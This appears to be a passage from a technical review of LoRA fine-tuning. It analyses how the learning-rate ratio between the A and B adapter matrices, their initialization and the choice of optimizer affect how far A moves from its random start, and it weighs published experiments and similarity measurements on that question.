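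A slight preference for one direction greatly increases how far A moves. If each entry moves in its preferred direction 60% of the time, the displacement reaches 100% in about 210 steps.

Early in training, the steps seem fairly consistent. Goel (2025), in *LoRA Training Dynamics*, trained a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.2-1B and tracked the cosine between A's single row, a, and the input direction to which the gradient responded most strongly. The cosine started near zero and rose sharply within a few steps. Goel explains this with plain gradient descent. If G is the gradient with respect to BA, then B's single column, b, is proportional to −Ga, and each update multiplies a by I + ηGᵀG, which amplifies the strongest direction most. The derivation holds G fixed, but in the real run the direction kept changing and A never matched it perfectly.

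Even a small displacement can also change A's direction visibly. After ten consistent steps in the width-4,096 example, A's displacement is 22%, and its row has a cosine of about 0.22 with the direction of those steps, compared with about 0.016 for a random row.

Learning-rate schedules reduce these distances. Chen and colleagues raise the rate linearly over the first 5% of steps, then lower it along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. With this schedule, A moves about 55% as far as it would at a constant peak rate if all the steps have the same sign, and about 63% as far if their signs are random.

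### Changing the ratio while B's rate stays fixed

Here we hold B's rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ and vary λ by changing A's rate. The feature change below is again the upper limit for a single perfectly aligned input.

| λ | A's rate | Displacement per step | Feature change per step | Steps to 100%, all agree | Steps to 100%, 60% agree | Steps to 100%, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 35% | 2,300% | 3 | 7 | 8 |
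| 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2% | 140% | 45 | 210 | 2,000 |
| 16 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.14% | 9% | 720 | 3,600 | 520,000 |

In a run of 1,000 steps at λ = 1, steps with random signs would displace A by about 70%. At λ = 16 they would displace it by about 4%, and even perfectly consistent steps would displace it by no more than about 140%. So in a run of that length, A could stay close to its initial values at λ = 16, but probably not at λ = 1. At λ = 1/16, A would retain almost nothing of its initial values after a few dozen steps, if training remained stable at such a high learning rate.

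A displacement of 70% from random signs would not mean that A had learned anything, because the steps would have no consistent relation to the inputs or the task. The features would also change by about 70%, without the √n amplification.

These figures depend on how λ reached 16. Leaving A's rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ and raising B's to 3.2 × 10⁻³ also gives λ = 16, but A's timescale remains 45 steps. Dividing A's original rate by four and multiplying B's by four gives the same ratio, with a timescale of 180 steps for A.

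### Four settings, two quantities

The most useful account of what λ does comes from Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company. It lists four settings that govern LoRA training: the multiplier α, the scale of A's random start, and the two learning rates. With Adam and ε = 0, training is unchanged if, for any positive p and q, we replace

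- α with α/(pq)
- A's initial scale σ with pσ
- A's rate η_A with pη_A
- B's rate η_B with qη_B

To see why, suppose that at some step A is p times as large as in the original run and B is q times as large. Their product is pq times as large, and the new α cancels that factor, so the model is the same. The gradients of A and B shrink by factors of p and q. Adam ignores constant factors in the gradient, so both matrices take steps in the original proportions and the relation still holds at the next step. (The article adds that a nonzero ε must be divided by q. That is right for B, but A's ε must be divided by p.)

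Two of the four settings are therefore redundant. Thinking Machines describes the remaining freedom with two quantities:

initial slope = α × σ × η_B

timescale of A = σ / η_A

The first determines how fast the adapter's output grows at the start of training, when B is still near zero. The second is the step count from the worked example.

Inferring A's movement from λ requires knowing α and A's initial scale. For example, a run with α = 32 and λ = 1 is equivalent to one with α = 2 and λ = 16 if A has the same initial values and learning rate in both. B's learning rate is then sixteen times higher in the second run, but A follows exactly the same path.

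What people usually do is fix λ and sweep the overall learning rate. Raising both rates together increases the slope and shortens the timescale by the same factor, so the product of the two quantities does not change. That product is

α × σ² × λ

and it determines which combinations of slope and timescale a learning-rate sweep can reach. Increasing λ to 16 gives access to the same combinations as increasing α sixteenfold or making A's start four times larger.

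This may help reconcile two findings. Thinking Machines used α = 32, equal rates and the uniform start described above, and reports that it couldn't improve on these settings. Hayou and colleagues found that ratios of about 4 to 8 worked best for RoBERTa-base, a text model, with the random-A start. They used α = 8 and rank 8 in their main RoBERTa tests. If the initial scale is the same, equal rates at α = 32 correspond to a ratio of 4 at α = 8, so Thinking Machines may already have been getting most of the benefit of LoRA+. This is a conjecture, because the two teams used different models and data, and Thinking Machines doesn't list the alternatives it tried.

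### A lower ratio is a smaller random start

The equivalence between a ratio of 16 and an initial scale four times larger is one case of this invariance. For any ratio λ, keeping α fixed and setting p = √λ and q = 1/√λ makes both learning rates √(η_A η_B) and the initial scale √λ × σ. A ratio of 1/16 is therefore equivalent to an initial scale four times smaller.

This is why lowering λ makes A move further relative to its random start. If we lower λ by raising A's rate while B's stays fixed, the equivalent run at equal rates has a smaller start and a larger α. For λ = 1/16, the start is 16 times smaller and α is 16 times larger.

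The same conversion applies to the initialization proposed in *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates*, which gives A's initial entries a variance proportional to 1/n² instead of 1/n and suggests starting with a ratio of about n. If the constant of proportionality is the same, A starts √n times smaller than usual. Setting p = √n and q = 1/√n restores the usual start and makes the two rates equal. With ε = 0 and no weight decay, the paper's small start with λ = n is therefore the same training run as standard LoRA with λ = 1, at a rate √n times the one given for A. At n = 4096, a start 64 times smaller and a ratio of 4,096 cancel exactly. The invariance would then predict that high ratios are as stable with this initialization as equal rates are with the standard one, but gives no reason to expect a different A.

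### Does a higher rate for B slow A down?

Raising η_B alone makes the initial slope steeper but does not change how far A moves per step. Thinking Machines remarks that the higher rate for B in LoRA+ is equivalent to increasing σ/η_A, so that A changes on a longer timescale. Taken literally, this is wrong, because that timescale depends on A's initial scale and learning rate, not on B's rate.

The remark is right if we then re-tune the learning rates. Suppose both rates start at 2 × 10⁻⁴ and we raise B's sixteenfold. The adapter's output now grows sixteen times faster at first, which may be too fast, so someone using LoRA+ would lower both rates while keeping λ = 16. Returning B's rate to 2 × 10⁻⁴ restores the initial growth rate and gives A a timescale of 720 steps. The product of the two rates controls the part of the output that both factors have learned. If we keep that product at its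 original value instead, A's rate falls to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and its timescale rises to 180 steps. Re-tuning would therefore lengthen A's timescale by a factor of roughly 4 to 16, depending on which part of the output limits the learning rate.

The article probably assumes this re-tuning. It describes the step when making a different recommendation, to use a higher α at high rank. Both learning rates must then come down to compensate, which makes A's rate smaller relative to A's initialization. The same reasoning applies to a higher rate for B, since multiplying η_B by 16 has the same effect as multiplying α by 16.

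If we compensate by lowering α, however, A's timescale doesn't change. A's final learning rate and initial scale, rather than the ratio, show whether LoRA+ slowed A down in a particular experiment.

The decomposition in *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates* supports this. In its scaling estimates, the part of the adapter's output that passes through the initial A and the part that passes through A's learned change are both proportional to η_B. If we divide the second part by the first, η_B cancels, and the ratio after t consistent steps is of order t√n × η_A/σ. This is the feature change from the beginning of the section multiplied by t.

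B's rate can still affect A indirectly, as in the one-output model, where a faster B left A less time to change.

### Short and long runs

Early in training, B is close to zero, so changes to A hardly affect BA. As B grows, the same change to A affects the model more. Thinking Machines describes this as a built-in schedule in which LoRA's effective learning rate rises during training, and therefore expects short runs to need higher rates. Its preliminary estimate is that the best LoRA rate is about 15 times the best full fine-tuning rate in runs of up to roughly 100 steps, and about 10 times in longer ones.

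In a shorter run, A takes fewer steps and B stays smaller, so each step in A changes the product BA less. In 100 steps at λ = 16, with B's rate held at 2 × 10⁻⁴, A's displacement can't exceed about 14%. At λ = 1, it could pass 200% if the steps all had the same sign, or reach only 22% if their signs were random.

Thinking Machines reports that B had a larger spectral norm than A by the end of the full runs on the instruction dataset Tulu3 and the reasoning dataset OpenThoughts. In the width-4,096 example with rank 8, B would need about 17 steps to match A's initial spectral norm if the steps were perfectly consistent, or about 2,000 if their signs were random. Since B starts at zero and trains at the same rate as A, its updates probably accumulated more consistently than A's, although layers with more outputs than inputs would also favour B. In either case, B was large enough for A's updates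 to affect the layer's output during at least the later part of training. The comparison doesn't show how far A moved, because a matrix can change direction completely without changing its norm.

Comparing the norms of A and B can also mislead, because B's norm grows faster even when their updates are the same size. B starts at zero, so its norm rises in direct proportion to its movement. A moves mostly perpendicular to its random start, so its initial norm and its displacement combine like the legs of a right triangle. If A moves by 20% of its initial norm, its norm rises by only about 2%, while a B of the same shape that moves equally far goes from zero to 20% of A's initial norm. A can therefore move considerably while its norm stays nearly flat. Wu and colleagues plotted the average norms of A and B while fine-tuning a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and observed that B's norm was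 smaller but grew faster. They took this as a sign that B was receiving larger updates, but B's norm would also grow faster with equal updates.

### Weight decay

AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay coefficient w. Chen and colleagues use w = 0.01. At a constant rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the shrinkage is two parts in a million per step and about 2% over 10,000 steps. With w = 0.1, the total over 10,000 steps would be about 18%. This shrinkage counts towards A's displacement, although it isn't learning. It doesn't change the directions of A's rows, so it doesn't affect a comparison of directions.

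Weight decay also disturbs the equivalences above. Multiplying A's learning rate by p makes A decay p times faster, so the two runs match only if we divide A's decay coefficient by p and B's by q. In LoRA+ with a common coefficient, decay mostly shrinks B because B has the higher learning rate.

### Optimizers that ignore the scale of the factors

The ratio is ambiguous because Adam treats A and B as separate sets of weights. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that the loss can curve differently around two pairs of factors with the same product, so the two pairs can train differently. Some newer optimizers remove this dependence on the choice of factors by choosing the change to BA directly.

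Cesista, Simal and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Muon*, adapt Muon, an optimizer that sets all the nonzero singular values of its update to the same size. Their update for A, leaving out momentum, is

ΔA = −(η/2) (BᵀB)^(−1/2) msign((BᵀB)^(−1/2) ∇A)

where ∇A is A's gradient and msign replaces every nonzero singular value with 1. The factors of (BᵀB)^(−1/2) cancel the scale of B, so the change BΔA always has spectral norm η/2. The update for B mirrors this, and ΔB A also has spectral norm η/2. A and B each receive half of the permitted change in every step, and there is no λ to tune.

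If all the singular values of A equal a and all those of B equal b, the update changes A by η/(2b), which is a fraction η/(2ab) of its size, and changes B by the same fraction of its own size. This fraction is large while BA is small, and it is undefined at the standard start because B is zero. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026), which develops a related optimizer called sMuon, raises this as a numerical concern.

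Cesista and colleagues tested the invariance by multiplying one random factor by 9 and dividing the other by 9. They compared runs that corrected this imbalance at every step with runs that left it alone. The correction changed validation loss by about 0.00005 for LoRA-Muon, indistinguishable from zero, and by 0.02 for Spectron, a competing low-rank optimizer. All their experiments trained small character-level models on a Shakespeare text, so they are weak evidence about fine-tuning large models.

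Invariance alone doesn't guarantee better results. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* compared optimizers for fine-tuning the language model Qwen2.5-3B on code. The model solved 54.9% of the problems in the HumanEval programming test when fine-tuned with AdamW, 51.8% with sMuon and 43.3% with LoRA-Muon. Equal relative movement of A and B was evidently not enough to beat AdamW, which lets their relative movements differ.

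In *Balanced Low-Rank Adaptation*, Castin, Ablin and colleagues (2026) instead rescale and recombine the factors after each optimizer step so that BᵀB = AAᵀ, without changing BA. They prove that, for a one-layer linear model, this balanced form gives the loss its most favourable curvature near a solution. In tests, their method converged faster than LoRA.

Balancing makes the displacement of A almost meaningless as a measure of learning. In the width-4,096 example at rank 1, A still has its initial norm of about 0.58 after Adam's first step, because its gradient was zero, and B has a norm of about 0.013. Balancing gives both a norm of about 0.086. This shrinks A by 85%, although the training step did not change A and its single row still points in its random initial direction.

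## Experiments that vary the ratio and measure performance

Most experiments on the learning-rate ratio record accuracy or loss, not how far A moved. They can still help determine whether A learns, because they show which ratios work best, with which initialization, and sometimes at what learning rate for A. Hayou and colleagues ran the most detailed sweeps, training the same models over a grid of separate learning rates for A and B to see which combinations performed best.

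### A synthetic network

The first grid used a small network:

f(x) = W_out φ(BA φ(W_in x))

Here φ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The input has 5 numbers, the width is 100 and the rank is 4. The team left W_in and W_out at random values and trained only A and B, by gradient descent, on 1,000 examples of a sine function. They compared losses after 10 steps and after about 200, by which point training with reasonable learning rates had converged. Training and test losses were lowest when B's learning rate was far higher than A's.

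The plot's caption gives the opposite result, with a best rate of 2.78 for A and 0.000129 for B, but it almost certainly swaps the two labels. The main text contradicts it, and so does a rough calculation from the stated initial variances. In one step on a single example, updating A changes the prediction by about 500η_A times the current error, and updating B changes it by about 5η_B times the error. If 500η_A + 5η_B is above 2, the step overshoots so far that the error grows.

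| Rates | Change through A | Change through B |
|---|---|---|
| Best pair as printed | 1,390 | 0.0006 |
| Best pair with labels exchanged | 0.06 | 14 |
| Best equal rates (0.0215) | 11 | 0.1 |

Averaging the gradient over many different inputs lowers all these figures severalfold, which would put 11 and 14 near the limit of 2 and leave 1,390 far above it. Hayou and colleagues also observe that the best learning rates tend to be close to the edge of stability.

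The table has a more important implication for A. At the best equal rates, A accounts for about 99% of the first step's change, but at the best unequal pair it accounts for less than 1%. Compared with the best equal rates, A's rate is 167 times lower and B's is 129 times higher. The two contributions would balance at a ratio of about 100, which is the width of the network, whereas the best pair has a ratio of about 21,500. So the best setting in this experiment comes close to freezing A, at least early in training. (Each result averages only three runs, so the exact position of the optimum may be partly luck.)

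According to the appendix, this network's A and B both start with random values, so BA isn't zero when training begins, unlike with either of LoRA's usual initializations.

### RoBERTa-base and GPT-2

Hayou and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and GPT-2, an early text-generating model, on four tasks from the GLUE language-understanding benchmark: MNLI, QNLI, QQP (judging whether two questions mean the same thing) and SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive). The adapters had rank 8 and α = 8. They trained with AdamW for three passes through the data, or ten for SST-2, and averaged each result over three random seeds.

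The printed grid of learning rates also seems to have its labels reversed. It lists A rates from 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻³ and B rates from 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁴, so the highest possible ratio of B's rate to A's would be 8, yet the team recommends a ratio of about 16 for RoBERTa. The team also describes its nearly equal pairs as having ratios between 1 and 1.25, but a pair such as 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 4 × 10⁻⁴ has a ratio of 1.25 only if the larger number is B's rate.

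With the labels corrected, the grid has 42 pairs with ratios from 1/8 to 400. B's rate is higher in 34 of them, the rates are equal in two, and A's rate is higher in six. On every task, test accuracy was highest at a pair where B's rate was well above A's. The plots don't show how badly the weakest pairs did, because the team raised every accuracy below a cut-off to the cut-off value.

LoRA+'s advantage over nearly equal learning rates was larger on MNLI and QQP than on SST-2 and QNLI. Hayou and colleagues suggest that harder tasks need more efficient feature learning. They didn't measure A's features in these runs, so their explanation is an interpretation of the accuracy pattern. Harder tasks might also simply benefit more from larger updates to B.

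The comparison slightly favours unequal learning rates because it compares the best of 42 pairs with the best of only four nearly equal ones, both chosen by test accuracy. Results varied by about 0.1 percentage points between runs. If all the pairs were equally good, the wider search would still give unequal rates an apparent advantage of roughly 0.1 points. This is too small to explain the gains of 1 to 2% reported in the paper's summary, but it could account for part of a small gap on an easy task.

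### Llama-7b

The larger experiments used Llama-7b, which has a width of 4,096. In the first, the team made one pass through 100,000 training examples from Flan-v2, a collection of instructions and answers, and tested the model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They used rank 64 and α = 16 and adapted every linear layer except the embeddings. The model scored about 1.3 points higher with the best unequal pair of learning rates than with the best equal pair.

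The grid covered six learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ for each matrix, but the team tried only pairs in which B's rate was at least as high as A's. This left 21 pairs, with ratios from 1 to 100. They ran two seeds for pairs with equal rates and pairs near the optimum, and one seed for the rest.

The training loss did not follow the MMLU scores. With the initialization used in the main experiment, no pair with a higher learning rate for B than for A gave the best training loss. The team suggests that the grid may have been too coarse, or that overfitting doesn't require much feature learning. Either way, the gain on MMLU can't have come just from fitting the Flan data better. MMLU tests knowledge that the model mostly acquired in pretraining, so the better pair may have done less damage to that knowledge.

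In the second experiment, on MNLI, equal learning rates were nearly optimal. Hayou and colleagues again attribute the result to the task's difficulty, because MNLI is relatively easy for Llama, which reached its peak accuracy within one pass. But the two experiments also differed in rank. With α = 16 in both, the multiplier α/r on BA was 0.25 for Flan and 2 for MNLI. Changing the multiplier changes which training runs are possible at a given ratio, so the different results may not be due to the tasks alone.

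### Where the ratio of 16 came from

The starts matter as much as the ratios. Most of the main experiments used the random-B start, although standard LoRA uses the random-A start. The appendix states this for Llama on Flan. For RoBERTa and GPT-2, it can be inferred because the appendix introduces runs with the random-A start as additional experiments.

| Experiment | Start | Ratios in the grid | Best ratio |
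|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic network | Both matrices random | Below and above 1 | About 21,500, after correcting the labels |
| RoBERTa-base, main runs | Random B | 1/8 to 400 | About 16 |
| RoBERTa-base, extra MNLI runs | Random A | Both starts compared over two rates | About 4 to 8 |
| GPT-2 | Random B | 1/8 to 400 | Well above 1, varying by task |
| Llama-7b on Flan-v2, main runs | Random B | 1 to 100 | About 2 to 4 across the Llama experiments |
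| Llama-7b on Flan-v2, extra runs | Random A | 1 to 100 | Twice the ratio for the random-B start |
| Llama-7b on MNLI | Not stated | 1 to 100 | Equal rates nearly optimal |

The best-known LoRA+ ratio, 16, comes from runs in which A started at zero, so everything in A was learned, whatever the ratio. These runs therefore can't show whether a higher ratio moves A away from a random start.

The higher rate also served a different purpose in those runs. When B starts random, it lags behind A at equal rates, so a higher rate for B helps it catch up. In standard LoRA, A starts random, so the corresponding setting would be a higher rate for A. The two cases aren't exact mirror images, but they differ enough that a ratio tuned for one start may not suit the other.

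Because of the invariance of Adam training, the effect of raising α depends on the start. With the standard start, it is the same as raising the learning-rate ratio λ. With the random-B start, it is the same as lowering λ, because the runs that a learning-rate sweep can reach depend on α × σ_B² / λ, where σ_B is the size of B's initial entries.

The experiments with both initializations also don't suggest a simple correction. Compared with the random-B initialization, the standard one gave RoBERTa a smaller best ratio but doubled Llama's best ratio on Flan. It also raised Llama's best MMLU score by 0.6 points, nearly half the gain from changing the ratio.

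Even so, 16 has become a common default. He et al., for instance, describe LoRA+ as a method that sets B's rate to 16 times A's, without limiting this to the random-B start. For RoBERTa with the standard start, the best ratios are 4 to 8. If B's rate stays fixed, raising the ratio from that range to 16 divides A's rate by two to four, so A needs two to four times as many equally consistent steps to move the same distance.

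Differences in the LoRA multiplier, α/r, can make learning-rate ratios harder to compare across papers. Hayou and colleagues used α/r = 1 for RoBERTa, while the default configuration of He and colleagues has α/r = 2. On the same model with the standard initialization, a ratio of 16 at α/r = 2 is equivalent to a ratio of 32 at α/r = 1. A recommended ratio is therefore incomplete without the initialization, its scale and the multiplier.

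### Later comparisons with tuned baselines

A new method can look better than standard LoRA because its creators tuned it more carefully. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 studies of LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. By its criteria, the LoRA+ study is one of the minority that tuned the learning rate of the LoRA baseline. The criticism therefore applies less to LoRA+ than to many other variants, but this doesn't establish whether the gains from LoRA+ extend to newer models and tasks.

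The most direct retest is by He and colleagues, who compared 20 variants with standard LoRA. For text generation, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 mathematics examples, using rank 8, α = 16 and eight learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. LoRA+ had the best score of any variant, 75.59%, and standard LoRA reached 75.51%, a difference of one problem out of 1,319.

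Changing the learning rate had a far larger effect. At 10⁻⁶, standard LoRA scored 52.82%, almost 23 points below its result at 10⁻⁴. Several variants scored higher than standard LoRA at the low rate, including LoRA-GA, which uses the gradient to choose the initial matrices and scored 64.06%. LoRA-GA's advantage disappeared once standard LoRA was trained at a suitable rate.

He and colleagues also trained on 100,000 programming examples and tested on HumanEval. Only RandLoRA and RaSA scored higher than standard LoRA, both by small margins; LoRA+ did not. The team reports that standard LoRA's best results also matched or exceeded those of most variants for RoBERTa-base on GLUE and for an image model on seven classification tasks.

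These results weaken the case that a higher ratio improves final accuracy, but each configuration used only one random seed, and the text-generation tests covered one model and, in the main comparison, one rank. If the team used the ratio of 16 from their description with a standard initialization, that ratio was above the range that suited RoBERTa. A smaller ratio might have done slightly better, although having to tune the ratio for each model removes part of the method's original appeal.

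Lee and colleagues provide broader evidence about tuning, but they did not train LoRA+. They used four models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters and tested mathematics, programming, commonsense reasoning and instruction following. They tried four learning rates per factor of ten. On the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the best mathematics scores of standard LoRA and the nine variants they trained were within 0.84 points of one another. Across the main comparisons of models and tasks, the gaps were generally within 1 to 2 points.

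In the Gemma-3-1B experiments with a batch size of 64, standard LoRA scored 17.54% on mathematics at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 20.46% at 6.3 × 10⁻⁴. Raising the rates for A and B together gained almost three points without changing the ratio. Someone who had kept the baseline at 2 × 10⁻⁴ and raised only B's rate could easily have credited a similar gain to the ratio.

Another experiment comes close to testing a moderate ratio indirectly, by changing LoRA's multiplier. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) fine-tuned T5-Base, a text model, on five GLUE tasks. They swept the learning rate separately for each method and averaged results over three seeds. One method, rsLoRA, replaces the multiplier α/r with α/√r, which makes it about 2.8 times larger at their rank of 8. With Adam and the standard initialization, this is equivalent to keeping the original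 multiplier and giving B a learning rate about 2.8 times A's, apart from the effects of ε and weight decay.

The larger multiplier raised average accuracy from 88.93% to 89.11%. The largest improvement was 0.49 points, on SST-2. Accuracy on MNLI was 86.12% in both cases, even though MNLI was one of the tasks on which RoBERTa and GPT-2 benefited most from a higher ratio. This is only an indirect test on a different model, but it suggests that raising the ratio moderately helps a little once the learning rate is tuned. It is also consistent with Thinking Machines' failure to improve on equal rates with a large α.

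All of these comparisons use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) observes that people mostly use standard LoRA for reinforcement learning and questions whether it is the best choice. A ratio that works for supervised fine-tuning may not work there, because the gradients depend on answers that change as the model learns.

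### Ratios below 1

Ratios below 1 matter more to anyone who wants A to move away from its random start, but the sweeps test few of them. In the GLUE grid, only six of the 42 learning-rate pairs have a ratio below 1, and none goes below 1/8. Those runs also mostly used the random-B start, so they tell us little about standard LoRA, where A starts random, B starts at zero, and a ratio below 1 gives A the higher learning rate.

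The Llama grids include no ratios below 1, which makes two of their findings harder to interpret. Equal rates for A and B were nearly optimal on MNLI and gave the best training loss in the main Flan experiment. Both results lie at the edge of the grid, so a ratio of 1/2 or 1/4 might have worked as well or better.

The synthetic network gives the clearest evidence against a high rate for A, because its grid included rates for A both above and below B's. The result can be explained by the size of the initial updates. At the start, a given learning rate produces about 100 times as much change through A as through B, so A's rate reaches the stability limit first. But this calculation assumes gradient descent with both matrices initialized randomly. In standard LoRA, B starts at zero, so how high A's rate can go depends on how quickly B grows.

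### Why a better score doesn't show that A moved

Suppose we raise λ from 1 to 16 by increasing only B's learning rate, and accuracy improves. A still takes steps of the same size while B's are sixteen times larger, so the total update to the adapter has grown, and B alone could account for the improvement. B could learn faster even if A were frozen, because the adapter's output would still be B times a fixed set of random features.

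Faster training is not good evidence that both matrices are learning efficiently. Hayou and colleagues report speed-ups of up to about two times, but in the one-output model, training can speed up without this happening. Suppose n = 4096, A's output starts at 1 with a target of 1, and training uses sign-based Adam with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for A.

| Ratio | Steps to reach the target | Displacement of A |
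|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 155 | About 99% |
| 16 | About 38 | About 24% |

Here the higher ratio makes training about four times faster, but A moves only a quarter as far from its random start. The loss curves don't show how far A moved, so someone who saw only them might wrongly conclude that LoRA+ had fixed the problem with A's learning.

Real training usually runs for a set number of steps rather than to a target, so A may keep moving after most of the drop in loss. We would then need to know A's learning rate in the best run at each ratio, and preferably how far A moved. In the synthetic network, the best unequal pair used a much lower rate for A than the best equal pair. In the GSM8K comparison, LoRA+ and standard LoRA both did best at a nominal rate of 10⁻⁴. If this was A's rate in both cases, as in the usual definition of LoRA+, then A's maximum step size was about the same in both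 runs, and the difference was all in B's.

Similar accuracy doesn't show whether A learned, either. The two GSM8K runs differed by one problem, but their A matrices could have changed by very different amounts, because a higher learning rate for B also changes A's gradients. If a random A already provides features that B can use, A can change a lot without affecting the score.

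## Measurements of trained A matrices against their starting values

Trained A matrices can show how far A moved, which accuracy can't. Three teams have examined them, and their findings seem to conflict. Zhu and colleagues found that trained A matrices resembled one another only when they had started from the same random values. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, found the same in a larger model and concluded that A remains largely unchanged. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning*, compared trained A matrices with their starting values and concluded that training does update A. Whether these findings conflict depends on how the similarity scores respond to changes in A.

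### How the scores respond to movement

The simplest score is the cosine between the trained A and the initial A, with each matrix written out as one long list of numbers. Training usually moves A almost perpendicular to its random start, as noted earlier. If the change is exactly perpendicular, a displacement d gives

cosine with the start = 1/√(1 + d²)

norm relative to the start = √(1 + d²)

The cosine and the norm change little when A moves a small distance. At d = 0.1 the cosine is still 0.995, and at d = 0.3 the norm has risen by only 4%. The steady norm of A that Wu and colleagues observed is therefore weak evidence that A did not move.

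The plain cosine works for comparing A with its own start, but not for comparing adapters from different runs, because two A matrices with different entries can select the same input directions. For that, Zhu and colleagues and Ban and Ji use the overlap between row spaces. They find r perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of each A, put them in the columns of U₁ and U₂, and compute

overlap = ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖² / r

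with the Frobenius norm. The overlap is 1 if the two matrices have the same row space and 0 if their row spaces are perpendicular. Two unrelated random row spaces have an average overlap of r/n, which is about 0.004 for r = 16 and n = 4096, and 0.002 for r = 8.

The table converts displacement into each score, assuming that A's initial rows are perpendicular and equally long. The second-to-last column is for the case where each row moves in its own new direction, and the last is for the case where all the rows move along one new input direction.

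| Displacement | Rise in norm | Cosine with start | Overlap with start, separate directions | Overlap with start, one direction, r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 4% | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 41% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 124% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.88 |

The last column cannot fall below 7/8, however far A moves, because only one of the eight directions in the row space turns. This matters in practice because gradients tend to concentrate in a few directions. The overlap also stays at exactly 1 if training only stretches or recombines A's existing rows. A can therefore move far from its starting values while its row space still overlaps heavily with the original one.

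Low overlaps between different seeds can also be misleading. If two adapters start from unrelated seeds and both learn the same single input direction, while their other seven directions stay random, their overlap is about 0.13. This looks like almost no similarity on a plot from 0 to 1, but at n = 4096 it is about 65 times the chance level. Comparing only the strongest few singular directions of each matrix is more sensitive. *A Single Linear Layer Yields Task-Adapted Low-Rank Matrices* (2024) credits this method to Hu and colleagues, who introduced LoRA and used random Gaussian matrices as a baseline for some of their comparisons.

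### Adapters that share a start

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on GLUE benchmark tasks in three setups. They trained on MRPC, the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, with five random seeds. They also trained on four different tasks from the same starting values, and on those four tasks from different starting values.

B matrices trained on the same task were similar, even with different seeds, while those trained on different tasks were not. A matrices were similar only when they had the same initial values, regardless of the task. Zhu and colleagues plot these similarities but do not list the values. At rank 8, which they used in their main RoBERTa runs, the similarity expected by chance in a layer of width 1,024 is 0.008.

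Zhu and colleagues concluded that B does most of the learning. But when they repeated the experiment with A starting at zero and B at random, the pattern reversed, so the first result largely reflects which matrix started at random. A matrix that starts at zero contains only what training added, so two runs on the same task can produce similar versions of it. A matrix that starts with large random entries keeps a seed-specific part unless the changes from training are much larger. They still see a larger role for B. If the two matrices were interchangeable, the A matrices in the reversed runs would have been about as alike as the B matrices in the standard runs, but on average they were less alike.

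Ban and Ji trained LLaMA2-7B separately on classification and summarization examples from Dolly-15K, a dataset of instructions and answers. They put rank-8 adapters on the attention query matrices and trained for three epochs at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The A matrices for the two tasks were highly similar when the runs shared a seed, but A matrices trained from different seeds had little similarity, even on the same task. B was less sensitive to the seed. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, Ban and Ji found some similarity between B matrices trained on different tasks, perhaps because both tasks came from the same dataset.

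They also compared each matrix before and after training. Because B is zero at the start, they used the checkpoint from the second step as the "before" version. This hardly affects A, which doesn't move at the first step and can move by only about 3% of its starting size at the second. A's overlap with this early version stayed high. They found the same pattern with Qwen2-7B, trained on 3,000 English examples from a multilingual task collection.

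A rough calculation for Qwen2-7B shows that A could move substantially and still overlap heavily with its starting value. The batch size was 32, with two gradient accumulation steps. If accumulation doubled the effective batch to 64, training took about 140 steps. The layer's width is 3,584, so with the usual uniform start and Adam, one full step moves an entry of A by about 3.1% of its typical initial size. If the steps had random signs, 140 of them would move the entry by about 37% of that size. The cosine with the start would then be 0.94, and the overlap would be about 0.88 if each row moved in its own direction. Many readers would call matrices with that much overlap highly similar.

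The contrast with B is also less informative than it looks. After two steps, B is still close to zero, so almost any further training changes it greatly relative to its size. A starts with much larger entries, so B would appear to change far more even if both matrices moved equally far in absolute terms.

Ban and Ji also split the change in each column of A into length and direction, and found that A changed mainly in length. However, the direction measure is less sensitive to small movements. If the entries of a rank-8 A move at random by a displacement d, column lengths change in proportion to d, but the direction score, which is one minus the cosine, changes by only about d²/2. At d = 0.3 the direction score is about 0.04. We would expect any modest movement to give a low score, so a low score doesn't show that A's directions were especially stable.

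### "Updated" and "largely unchanged" can both be true

Guo and colleagues studied federated learning, in which several clients train on their own data and send weights rather than data to a central server. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on RTE, a small task about whether one sentence follows from another. They divided the data among three clients, evenly in one version and with increasing differences between the clients' data in two others.

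The A matrices were more similar across clients than the B matrices, which became less similar as the clients' data diverged. To check that training had changed A, Guo and colleagues plotted the cosine similarity between each client's trained and initial A for the query and value matrices in every layer. The trained matrices differed from the initial ones, and the team concluded that training had updated them. The paper shows the cosines only as curves and gives no values in the text, so it doesn't establish a numerical size for the change.

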